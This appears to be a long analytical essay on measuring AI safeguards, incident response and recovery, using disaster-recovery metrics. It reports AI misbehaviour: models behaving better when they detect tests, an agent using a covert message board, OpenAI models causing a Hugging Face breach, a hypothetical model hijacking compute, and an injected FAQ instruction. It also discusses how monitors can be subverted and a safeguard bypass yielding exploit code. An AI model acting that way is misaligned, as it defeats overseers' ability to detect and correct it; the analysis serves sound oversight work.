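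The two safeguards could fail together, for example because one wrong setting disables both or the same unusual wording confuses both. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor could then share a blind spot with the model it watches. The paper proposes that independent evaluators work inside a lab and test separately whether its monitors cover every internal deployment, whether they would detect an agent operating outside the lab's control, and whether they are trustworthy.

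A lab can measure the overlap by testing the monitor on the requests that get past the filter. A good filter lets few through, so the estimate will be imprecise. If testers find 20 such requests and the monitor misses 10, the best estimate of the overlap is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. With a filter that misses 10%, the share of requests getting through both could be between about 2.7% and 7.3%, even if the testers' requests were typical of real ones.

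How the safeguards are connected also matters. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August begins with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and pass possible problems to more expensive investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. In a chain like this, a later layer checks only what an earlier one passes on, which reduces false alarms and cost. But two layers that each miss 10% of bad actions independently would together catch only 81%, less than the 90% that either would catch alone. Overlapping misses help in a chain, raising the figure to 85% if half of them coincide. A lab that describes its monitoring as "four layers" therefore hasn't said whether another layer can catch what one misses.

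### An AI version of the road metric

The mitigation metric for roads averages the number of reliable pathways between places. As an illustration, an AI developer could average the expected number of working safeguards on each route to harm:

expected working safeguards = average over all routes of Σₖ cₖ dₖ

Here k indexes the safeguards on a route, c is the share of cases a safeguard covers, and d is the chance that it works when it operates. Any one working safeguard blocks a route to harm, whereas a pathway for ambulances fails if any one road on it fails. The figures below are invented, and the monitor is the safeguard that catches 57%.

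| Route to harm | Safeguards and their chance of working | Expected working safeguards | Chance that none works, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks help with a weapon | Filter 0.9, account monitor 0.5 | 1.40 | 5% |
| A thief copies the model | Network controls 0.7 | 0.70 | 30% |
| An internal agent exceeds its permissions | Isolated environment 0.8, monitor 0.57 | 1.37 | 8.6% |

The average is 1.16. Suppose the lab can afford one of three upgrades, all at the same price:

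- A second filter that works 70% of the time would raise the average to 1.39.
- An extra control against theft that works 60% of the time would raise it to 1.36.
- Running the internal monitor on every workload would raise it to 1.28.

The metric ranks the second filter higher, which is probably the wrong choice. The filter would reduce the chance that a weapon request gets past every safeguard from 5% to 1.5%, while the extra control would reduce the chance of a successful theft from 30% to 12%. Unless weapon requests are much more common or more harmful than thefts, the lab should choose the control. The average gives a third safeguard on a well-defended route the same weight as a second one on a weak route, just as the roads metric for emergency access could hide a district with no open pathway to a hospital.

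A lab could also set a minimum standard for every route to severe harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal in conventional safety work. An AI developer could similarly require that no route depend on a single safeguard. The theft route would fail that test. To apply the rule, the lab would need to map the routes and have some idea of which safeguards fail together, but it wouldn't need precise failure rates.

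### Can anyone estimate failure rates for an adversary?

An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can study a safeguard, try again, and switch to another route, as in Brown and Cox's example. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and can share what works. A 1% miss rate on a fixed set of test questions is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined person will succeed.

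Anthropic says it expects its protections against known chemical and biological weapons to remain hard to get around, but gives no guarantee because attackers keep adapting. It has a similar reservation about AI systems, which may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in connection with fixed tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate will be lower in the test than in real use.

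OpenAI tests its monitors by running them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Recorded incidents are a biased sample because they include only those that somebody noticed. Audits use real activity but can find only what the auditors recognise. Red-teaming comes closest to simulating an adaptive adversary, but its results depend on the testers' skill and time and don't show how often real attackers will try.

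For accidents, such as an agent deleting files through a misunderstanding, it seems reasonable to estimate failure rates if a lab has enough cases and keeps updating the estimates. For deliberate attacks, the amount of work needed to defeat a safeguard is more informative than a failure rate. A lab should report that amount with the testers' expertise, their tools and the model version, because a safeguard that takes an expert ten hours to defeat might take far less time with help from a newer AI model.

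Repair time matters as much as the time attackers need to find a weakness. Suppose attackers need ten days to find a weakness and the lab needs ten days to fix it, after which the attackers start again. Even if the lab learns of each weakness as soon as it is found, the attackers have a working attack half the time. Doubling their search time to 20 days reduces this to a third of the time, and so does halving the repair time to five days. If attackers keep a weakness secret, fast repair doesn't help until the lab discovers it.

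One published case gives a rough upper limit on repair time. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test of OpenAI's monitoring that ended on August 11. By October 22, OpenAI had told METR that all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards were fixed, according to *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The repairs therefore took at most about ten weeks from the end of the test. OpenAI may have finished some much sooner, so repair times for each weakness, sorted by severity, would be more useful.

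### Testing the people as well as the safeguards

Labs need to measure preparedness separately from safeguards, because safeguards can work while nobody responds to their alerts. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked possible security projects in *AI Security Priorities*, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and related fields. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. This suggests the experts see them as a cheap improvement more than an urgent one. Standards for red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they disclosed that the recommendations could expand its market.

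A playbook is an input, and a lab has to run an exercise to find out whether people can follow it. One procedure in OpenAI's monitoring rules would be easy to drill. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

For example, an exercise leader could trigger a harmless but realistic alert late on a Sunday and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to pause the work. The leader could make the evidence ambiguous to see whether the team pauses when the 30 minutes are up or gives itself more time. Another drill could remove a key person or take the usual chat system offline. Useful scores would include the share of drills in which the team met the deadline and the share of problems from one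 exercise that the lab fixed before the next.

Developers already run exercises that test their technical safeguards. OpenAI has teams of its models try to escape from isolated environments or reach the internet, EconoTimes reports. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, the company also checks whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions by that model. These exercises can reveal barriers that fail or monitors that miss unsafe actions, but they needn't involve the people who would make decisions during an incident.

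The test that Rein and Kaufman describe went further by bringing in outsiders. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks at OpenAI. They had access to the company's code and to the monitors' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly examined what share of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. In their 61-page internal report, they identified several previously unknown weaknesses.

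Outsiders with this much access can check a lab's account of its own safeguards, which isn't possible with a public questionnaire. But the test covered the system as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it. METR had not checked the repairs when it published its account in October. Repeating the exercise could check the expanded system and the repairs, and including an unannounced alert would test the people on call.

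## What can be measured while an incident is under way?

Once an alert has reached someone on call, the most useful measurements are times. In the emergency phase of the road model, crews try to reconnect every district to a hospital as soon as possible. Similarly, a lab tries to stop a model from doing further harm. Stopping it within two hours can be a good or terrible response, depending on when the lab starts counting.

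### Whose clock

The start is the moment the harm or breach begins, which staff usually have to work out afterwards from logs. The first signal is the earliest sign to reach the lab, such as a monitor's alert or a customer's complaint. Recognition comes when a named person or team concludes that this is an incident. Escalation is complete when the case reaches somebody with the authority to stop the model, and containment is complete when the incident causes no further harm. Notice comes when the people affected learn what happened.

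| Interval | From | To | Whose clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Start | Recognition | The lab's, with the start filled in later by investigators |
| Triage time (part of detection) | First signal | Recognition | The monitoring team's |
| Containment time | Recognition | Containment | The lab's |
| Escalation time (part of containment) | Recognition | Escalation | The on-call team's, until a decision-maker answers |
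| Notice time | First harm to a person | Notice | The affected person's |

The first sign of an incident may appear long before anyone recognizes the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was.

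*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends declaring an incident when events meet criteria set beforehand. Without such criteria, a lab that publishes only its containment time can look faster the longer it waits to declare an incident, because staff can investigate and prepare before the declaration.

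Notice time can also be much longer when it is counted from the harm rather than from when the lab recognises the incident. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files at 1 a.m., the lab recognises the incident at 11 a.m., and it tells the customer at noon. The lab can truthfully report that it gave notice within an hour, but the customer went 11 hours without knowing. Legal reporting deadlines have their own starting points.

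The steps don't always happen in order. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes an imaginary model that hijacks requests meant for other copies of itself to gain computing power. From 1 a.m., about 15% of its answers are unrelated to the question, and over the next hour this rises to 30%. So many customers mark answers as unsatisfactory that an automatic limit then cuts off all but a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that there has been a hack. The chief executive and head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the playbook and shuts the model down without them. Partial containment comes before recognition, and escalation takes almost no time because the playbook had already given the team leader the authority to act.

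The automatic limit in this story reacts more slowly than its 3% threshold suggests. It trips when customers mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, but people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, and software consumes the rest. If the limit counts complaints as a share of all answers, the hijacking can't trip it until about 30% of answers are wrong, even if everyone who sees a bad answer complains. A software check on the answers could have raised the alarm much earlier.

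### What an hour is worth

Suppose a flaw in a model allows 200 harmful sessions an hour, and the lab takes 10 hours to detect the problem and two more to contain it. Users would complete 2,400 harmful sessions. Halving the detection time would prevent 1,000 of them, while halving the containment time would prevent 200.

The rate may also grow, for instance because users share a working method online. If it starts at 200 an hour and doubles every four hours, the total after T hours is:

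harmful sessions = 200 × (4 / ln 2) × (2^(T/4) − 1)

| | Steady rate | Rate doubles every four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours to detect, 2 to contain | 2,400 | 8,080 |
| Detection halved to 5 hours | 1,400 | 2,730 |
| Containment halved to 1 hour | 2,200 | 6,610 |

When the rate of sessions is growing, halving the containment time prevents about 1,470 sessions, seven times as many as at a steady rate. Halving the detection time still prevents more, about 5,350.

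Halving detection time saves five hours here, while halving containment time saves one, only because detection takes longer to begin with. An hour saved at either stage shortens the incident equally and prevents the same number of sessions. A lab deciding where to spend money should therefore compare the cost of saving an hour at each stage. If giving the night shift permission to act would cut an hour from containment, it may be a better use of money than a new monitor that cuts an hour from detection.

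Counting sessions works badly when one session can do most of the damage. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a design for a dangerous pathogen from a model. Disabling the account contains the incident if the user has not shared the design. If the design is already circulating widely, containment has failed, although new restrictions may still stop others from getting such designs from the model. For such cases, a lab should record whether containment came before the irreversible step, as well as how long it took.

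### Ways to contain a model

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. They proposed a framework of five kinds of "deployment corrections", which a developer can combine. They discuss the downsides of a shutdown in the most detail, and some of the other downsides in the table are inferences from what each option does.

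| Option | Examples | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account or group, or admit only approved users | Users of other companies' apps are hard to identify, and an approved list shuts out many harmless people |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, or the number of users | Slows the harm without ending it, and slows heavy legitimate users too |
| Limit capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider, stop customers from training it further | Breaks products that need the feature, such as those that send long documents |
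| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, remove access to tools | Requires knowing what customers do, and can make agents useless |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy the model, require independent review before any return | Breaks customers' products, may endanger lives in some industries, and sends business to competitors |

A partial restriction imposed immediately can prevent more harm than a faster full fix. In the example with 200 harmful sessions an hour, suppose engineers need two hours for the full fix, but staff can impose a cap at the moment of recognition that stops 80% of harmful sessions. The cap prevents 320 sessions, while halving the containment time prevents 200. With the growing rate, the figures are about 2,160 and 1,470. A lab should therefore record when each restriction took effect and how much harm continued under it.

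Exceptions for trusted customers can defeat a restriction. O'Brien and colleagues imagine another case, in which a company's filters are failing against a new attack. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Past withdrawals may make shutdown look easier than it would be now. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers had had time to build anything on either. They worry that companies will hesitate more once many products depend on a model, especially if less careful competitors would take their customers. Contracts that let a developer restrict service in an emergency would remove one reason for delay, but the developer would still lose business.

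### What later guidance changed

O'Brien and colleagues based their process on NIST's 2012 incident guide, which Nelson and colleagues replaced in April 2025. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The new guide replaces the old cycle of phases with six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It recommends sharing lessons as soon as staff learn them, rather than waiting until recovery ends, which could take months.

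Nelson and colleagues suggest that software should perform some containment actions automatically, while staff remain able to choose and carry out others by hand. An organisation could also authorise outsiders, such as its cloud provider, to contain certain incidents. Each measure can have a planned lifetime, from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent solution. A lab could then count the emergency restrictions still in force after their planned end date to see whether it was relying on improvised fixes.

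Responders sometimes delay containment deliberately. They may redirect an attacker to an isolated system and watch, to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that the attacker might reach other systems during the delay, and advise consulting lawyers first. When responders delay containment for this reason, the long containment time needs an explanation recorded with it.

The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, adapts the NIST guidance to different kinds of AI system. Staff can reset a model's memory if someone has planted false information in it, quarantine a poisoned document collection that a model draws on, or disable an agent's tools if it is misusing them. In the framework's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for the decisions to declare an incident and to take a model offline. Lawyers advise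 on taking the model offline, and AI engineers do it.

The same framework recommends making forensic copies of the model and its databases before containment. AI models often give different answers to the same question, so investigators may be unable to recreate an incident without the original records. But at 200 harmful sessions an hour, spending half an hour on copies would allow 100 more. Pausing a system without deleting anything avoids much of this conflict between preserving evidence and stopping harm. Continuous logging also helps by saving part of the evidence in advance.

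The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from the government-backed Japan AI Safety Institute, assesses a system on two qualities. Observability is how well staff can understand what the system is doing and on what basis, and controllability is their ability to stop or change its behaviour. The book matches observability to detection and analysis, and controllability to containment and recovery.

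Staff may be unable to stop an incident if they can observe a system but not control it, and they may shut down far more than necessary if they have control but can't observe what is happening. In one of the Institute's invented scenarios, a call-centre assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free because somebody has hidden an instruction in its list of frequently asked questions. A company that can't trace the cause suspends the whole operation. A company with good observability and control isolates the altered list, switches to a safe one, and keeps answering calls.

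This adds to the 2023 toolkit because a lab can choose a narrow restriction only if it knows which part of the system has failed. The Institute calls the two qualities measurable, but its grid only classifies systems as observable or not and controllable or not. The Coalition recommends technical drills that measure response times. A lab could get numbers from such drills by timing how long staff take to find a planted fault and how long they then take to isolate it.

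Guidance for incidents without an attacker is less developed. Nelson and colleagues wrote about cybersecurity, but a model giving dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user may not be a security incident. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe plans for two strands of work, one on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety.

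### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

OpenAI's August 2026 rule gives responders 30 minutes after the system pages them to show that a severe alert is false. Otherwise they should pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alert is real. If work instead continued until somebody proved it was dangerous, a confusing incident could run for days.

For the step before, OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. OpenAI could therefore meet both targets even if an incident continued for an hour after detection. Neither target limits how long the activity can go on before the system detects it, so OpenAI could always meet both and still take a long time to detect incidents.

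The rule seems designed mainly for work inside the company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes it as a duty to pause "the training run or evaluation". Stopping one of these delays the company's work and costs it money, whereas stopping a model that customers use could harm people who had nothing to do with the incident.

Letting work continue during the check is a gamble on the alert being false. Suppose p is the chance that it is genuine, h is the harm per hour if a real incident continues, and c is the cost per hour of pausing harmless work. Ignoring the cost of restarting, it is better to pause first and check afterwards if:

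p × h > (1 − p) × c

If two in five alerts were genuine, for example, a lab should pause first whenever an hour of a real incident would do more than 1.5 times as much damage as an hour's unnecessary pause. If only one alert in 100 were genuine, the incident would have to do more than 99 times as much damage as the pause. Even that higher threshold seems easy to reach when an agent might be breaking into another company's systems, but not when it might be cheating on a coding test.

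Some failures happen too fast for any 30-minute check. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2012 fault in Knight Capital's trading software, which lost the firm $440 million in under an hour. At an even pace, it would have lost more than $220 million in half an hour. They recommend considering automatic responses to clearly defined threats with irreversible effects, such as the theft of a model. People would still need a way to act when an unforeseen problem crosses no preset threshold. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. One drawback is that anyone who learned how to trigger the shutdown could halt the lab's work.

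False alarms can also slow the response to real ones. Suppose a team needs 20 minutes to clear an alert and handles one at a time. If alerts arrive every 15 minutes, the team clears the fourth one 35 minutes after it arrived, past the deadline. The team would then have to pause work that is probably harmless or start dismissing alerts without a proper look, which O'Brien and colleagues call alert fatigue. They suggest grading both alerts and responses, with a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering outputs and a high one for shutdown.

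A lab should publish two error rates for the rule: the share of pauses that turned out to be unnecessary, and the share of dismissed alerts that turned out to be genuine. The second is harder to measure because someone has to re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts. Without it, a team that dismissed every alert would have no errors to report, however many genuine alerts it missed. A rule that tells people to stop when in doubt can be expected to cause some unnecessary pauses, so a lab that reports none is probably stopping too rarely.

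### A way to stop every channel

In the road model's emergency phase, the first aim is to give every district at least one open pathway to a hospital. As an illustration, an AI developer could require that every deployment channel have at least one working way to be stopped, and that essential users keep a safe fallback. A deployment channel is a route by which people or software reach the model. For each channel, the lab would count:

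working stops = Σₖ ∏ₗ sₗ

The index k runs over the ways to stop the channel, and l runs over everything each one depends on, such as a person who can authorise it, an engineer with the right access, and a working control. The value of s is 1 if that element works and 0 if it doesn't. An off switch therefore contributes nothing if the only person who can authorise its use can't be reached. The results below are from an invented drill at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

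| Channel | Ways to stop it | Working stops | Essential user | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own app | Block accounts, disable features, switch off | 3 | None | Not needed |
| Connection for other companies' software | Cancel access keys, switch off | 2 | Ambulance dispatcher | Tested manual procedure |
| Copy on a partner's servers | Telephone the partner | 0, because nobody answered | Hospital | Earlier version of the model, untested for the fault |
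| Internal agents | Cancel their credentials | 1 | None | Not needed |

The lab averages 1.5 working stops per channel but fails the requirement because it can't stop the partner's copy. The lab should first arrange a phone number that someone at the partner answers at night. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that require partners holding a copy of a model to comply when the developer decides to restrict it.

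The lab should also record how long the slowest channel takes to stop. If the app takes five minutes and the partner's copy takes 90, the incident may continue for 90 minutes. Similarly, the road planners look for the repair schedule that reconnects the last district soonest.

The hospital's fallback fails as well. An earlier version of a model may share the fault, and in the story of the hijacked requests, the developer refuses to bring back older versions until it has checked them. Leaving essential users on the current model can be no better. In that story, they keep receiving irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests after the automatic limit cuts off everyone else. Other possible fallbacks include ordinary software and human staff. Developers can require customers to maintain a fallback, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that some customers may not do so or may build an inadequate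 one. For a few uses, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, they think it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to depend on a fallback.

Notifying essential users is part of containment. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting them before other customers so that they can switch systems. The useful measure is whether an essential user, such as a dispatcher, heard before the service stopped and had enough time to switch. A general announcement sent an hour after the service stopped might meet a target for notice but leave the dispatcher without a working system in the meantime.

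### Weights that have already left

All these controls work only if the developer runs the model or has an agreement with whoever does. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, users can run copies without its filters or account checks, and the developer cannot turn those copies off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

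Stolen weights create the same problem, and so would a model that copied itself to outside computers. The developer can still take the files off its own site, ask others to stop distributing them, and warn people. These steps may reduce the number of new copies, but they don't affect existing ones.

If a model's weights are released, cloud companies could contain some of the damage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run on big computing clusters, whose owners could help detect a harmful deployment, identify who is behind it, and shut it down. Someone running a copy on private hardware would be much harder to reach. An incident involving released weights may therefore have no containment time, in which case the lab should record it as uncontained instead of leaving it out of its figures.

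Released weights can also make other models harder to contain. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of a company whose filters are failing, the attackers use a rival's leaked model to devise their attacks. The company can't switch off the leaked model, so it withdraws its own, obtains a copy of the leaked one, and trains its defences against that copy before restoring service.

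## What does recovery mean after an AI incident, and how is it measured?

People use "recovery" to mean three things. One is restoring service, so that users can do what they did before. Another is repairing harm, by returning what people and organisations lost or compensating them. The third is removing the cause, so that the same failure doesn't recur when the system restarts.

The three ran on different timetables in Japan after the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011. The Reconstruction Agency's *Recovery, Revitalization* (2026) gives figures for each. The government had opened 42% of its planned reconstruction roads by March 2016 and all of them by December 2021. Of the public housing units planned for people who had lost their homes, 58% were finished by March 2016 and all by December 2020, though survivors still receive mental health care. The wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear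 reactors are a continuing hazard that engineers can remove, unlike the cause of the earthquake, and they expect to finish between 2041 and 2051. By April 2025, two trial retrievals had brought out less than a gram of fuel debris.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on June 9, 2026: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had to cut off every customer because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.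 Its other models kept running.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests, to stop this technique.

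On June 26, the government allowed a first group of users to access Mythos again. The group comprised more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Fable had been available for three days and then unavailable for 19. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud were promised access as quickly as possible, but with no fixed date.

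In the road model, recovery depends on crews and materials. Here it also depended on government permission, because Anthropic could not have restarted Fable for everyone on the day its classifier was ready. A lab that needs such permission should report both the time until its fix was ready and the time it then waited for approval. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, so outsiders can't divide the 19 days between the two. A lab can also be partly responsible for the wait, since it can expect a longer review if it supplies poor evidence.

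It is debatable how much there was to recover from. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It considers the bypass minor, though it has an interest in saying so because it had to withdraw the product. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal did more harm than the bypass, and recovery mostly meant undoing the containment. Gruetzemacher expects a similar problem on a much larger scale after a serious loss of control, because societies would have to recover from the emergency shutdowns as well as from the AI system.

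The recovery may not be permanent. Bove points to the continuing risk that the government could turn the models off again.

### Repairing the harm

Anthropic apologised to customers on June 12 and thanked them for their patience on June 30. It did not offer refunds or compensation in either announcement. The announcements cover the return of service and the new safeguard, which are the first and third kinds of recovery.

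OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which covers the company's largest incident of the summer, has a similar emphasis. Its plan of action has four parts, all aimed at preventing or handling the next incident: more secure research infrastructure, more monitoring, better-aligned models and a centralised incident response process. Some of the repair work fell to the victim and its users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. It also apologised for the disruption, which OpenAI's models had caused.

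Disaster agencies put much more of their recovery effort into people's losses. *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, an April 2026 report from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), examines FEMA's aid after two hurricanes, the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires and the July 2025 Texas floods. By September 30, 2025, FEMA had received 2.88 million applications and provided $3.2 billion to 1.2 million individuals and households, or roughly $2,700 each.

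FEMA also has a target for speed. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS FY18-20 Annual Performance Report* gives the average number of days from an application to the first payment:

| Fiscal year | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 days or fewer | 78.5 days |
| 2020 | 9 days or fewer | 32.2 days |

FEMA missed both targets by a wide margin, which is a good reason to believe the measure wasn't designed to make the agency look good. An AI developer could use the same measure by timing how long a customer with a valid claim waits for restored data or a first payment.

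However, the average leaves out people who never receive a payment, and it measures time only from when people apply. In the two weeks after Hurricane Milton in October 2024, FEMA left up to 77% of daily calls to its helpline unanswered. GAO also describes letters that opened with "assistance not approved" in bold type when FEMA only needed insurance documents. Some survivors thought these were final refusals. If they give up, the average excludes them and makes the agency look faster than it was.

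A lab should therefore report what share of losses it has compensated, as well as how quickly it did so. The total should include the estimated losses of people who haven't made a claim. Otherwise a lab that paid ten claims in full would score 100% even if a thousand other customers had lost files and didn't know whom to ask. Finding the victims can be difficult. In July 2026, Anthropic tried to notify three organisations that its models had gained access to their systems during tests, but reached only two. Even a good estimate would leave out harms that money can't repair, such as the publication of someone's medical records.

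### Which state to return to

Returning to the old state makes sense for roads, which didn't cause the earthquake, but not for an AI model that caused the incident.

Disaster agencies don't always try to restore what existed before either. FEMA's home repair money is meant to make a house safe, sanitary or functional, which can leave it worse than before. Japan tried to improve on what existed before. Communities there developed 18,227 housing plots on higher ground, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *Status of Reconstruction and Reconstruction Efforts* (2021). Planners call this "build back better", which means using reconstruction to reduce the damage from the next disaster.

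Building back better can take a long time. The last plot was ready in December 2020, almost ten years after the tsunami. The number of people living in temporary housing peaked at 316,000 in April 2012. A lab that wants to replace a faulty model with a safer one would likewise need a fallback for its customers in the meantime.

Safety improvements made during recovery can also make the service worse for some users. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a Fable user's request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

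Suppose a hypothetical model answered 98 of every 100 harmless requests before an incident and answers 95 now that the lab has added a safeguard. A lab that measured only whether the model was available would report a full recovery, while one that counted useful answers would report 97% of the old service. The second measure is more accurate, but the lower figure shouldn't be a reason to remove the safeguard. The model's state before the incident is a sensible baseline for usefulness but a poor one for safety. The lab could set a new safety target before the restart, such as the share of attacks of a certain kind that the system must block, and publish the results for both usefulness and safety.

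### Which service to restart first

A recovery can be quick for most users or slow for most users and still end on the same day, like the two 300-day schedules in Shelby County that reached the same level of service after 88 and 178 days. To capture the difference, a lab can weight each service by its share of use before the incident:

service lost = Σ (share of use × days until return)

Suppose a lab has three services with 60%, 30% and 10% of its use, and can bring back one every two days.

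| Order of return | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 6 | Full days of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 60% | 90% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Middle, largest, smallest | 30% | 90% | 100% | 3.6 |
| Smallest first | 10% | 40% | 100% | 5.0 |

A lab that restores its largest service first loses the equivalent of three full days of service, and one that restores its smallest first loses five. Both recoveries finish on day 6, so a lab that reported only the finishing date would hide the two-day difference.

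The weights should come from figures from before the incident. If a lab used current figures, customers who had left for a competitor would drop out of the calculation, and the more of them had left, the better the recovery would look. Japan's seafood industry had a related problem. According to the Reconstruction Agency, 98% of its processing plants had resumed operations by 2021, but sales were still recovering.

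Now suppose that the largest service is also the riskiest, because the fault is most likely to reappear there. Restarting it first instead of last saves two full days of service. Let r be the amount by which the early restart raises the chance of a second incident, and L the cost of that incident, expressed in full days of service. The early restart is worthwhile only if:

r × L < 2

The lab should restore the largest service last if doing so lowers the chance of a second incident by more than 20 percentage points, assuming a second incident would do as much harm as losing ten days of service.

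The middle order is often a better compromise. It gives the lab two days of experience with the 30% service before the largest one returns, and loses only 0.6 days more than the fastest order. Assuming the same ten-day loss, the delay is worthwhile if those two days lower the risk by more than six percentage points. They will do so only if the two services are similar, because a fault in how a model uses software tools won't show up in a service where the model has no tools.

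The calculation also assumes that any harm can be traded off against lost service. That may be acceptable when the risk is another outage for the same customers, but not when it is a break-in at a company that never used the model. When outsiders could be severely harmed, a lab should first decide which services are safe enough to restart, then use the weights only to rank those. The weights also don't reflect who the users are, so a hospital that depends on the smallest service would always come last.

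In June 2026, the order in which models returned depended more on how far their users were trusted than on how many users there were. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first because it went to a limited group of approved organisations. A lab could likewise restart a large, risky service for a few well-known customers first, which would make the choice between restoring the largest or the smallest service first less stark.

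### Whether the fix holds

A lab can test whether it has removed the cause of an incident by watching for a recurrence, but a quiet period after a restart can be weak evidence. If an unfixed fault appears at random about once every four weeks, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in two weeks, and that chance falls to 5% only at 12 weeks. The same applies to internal work, such as the tests that OpenAI restarted in July 2026. A lab that reports no recurrence should say how long it has watched, how much people have used the system since the restart, and whether its monitors would detect the failure.

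It also has to define what counts as a recurrence. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% refers to one specific technique. If an attacker got the same result with different wording, the lab could count this as a new incident and still report no recurrences. A broader definition, such as any bypass that gives users the same dangerous ability, would make that record harder to achieve but more informative. Anthropic expects people to find more ways around its safeguards and thinks full protection is probably impossible.

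Waiting to see whether an incident recurs is slow, so a lab can also count how many corrective actions it has completed and how many outsiders have checked. If a lab promised 12 actions, has completed nine, and has had four confirmed by an independent evaluator, its scores are 75% and 33%. The second score is more useful, but both count a trivial change to a manual the same as a redesigned test network. A lab could avoid this by naming the few actions that must be complete before a restart.

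Some promises are too vague to measure. After the withdrawal, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor the main bypass-reporting channels around the clock. An evaluator could check this by submitting a report at 3 a.m. The company's promise to substantially scale up joint work with the government would be much harder to check.

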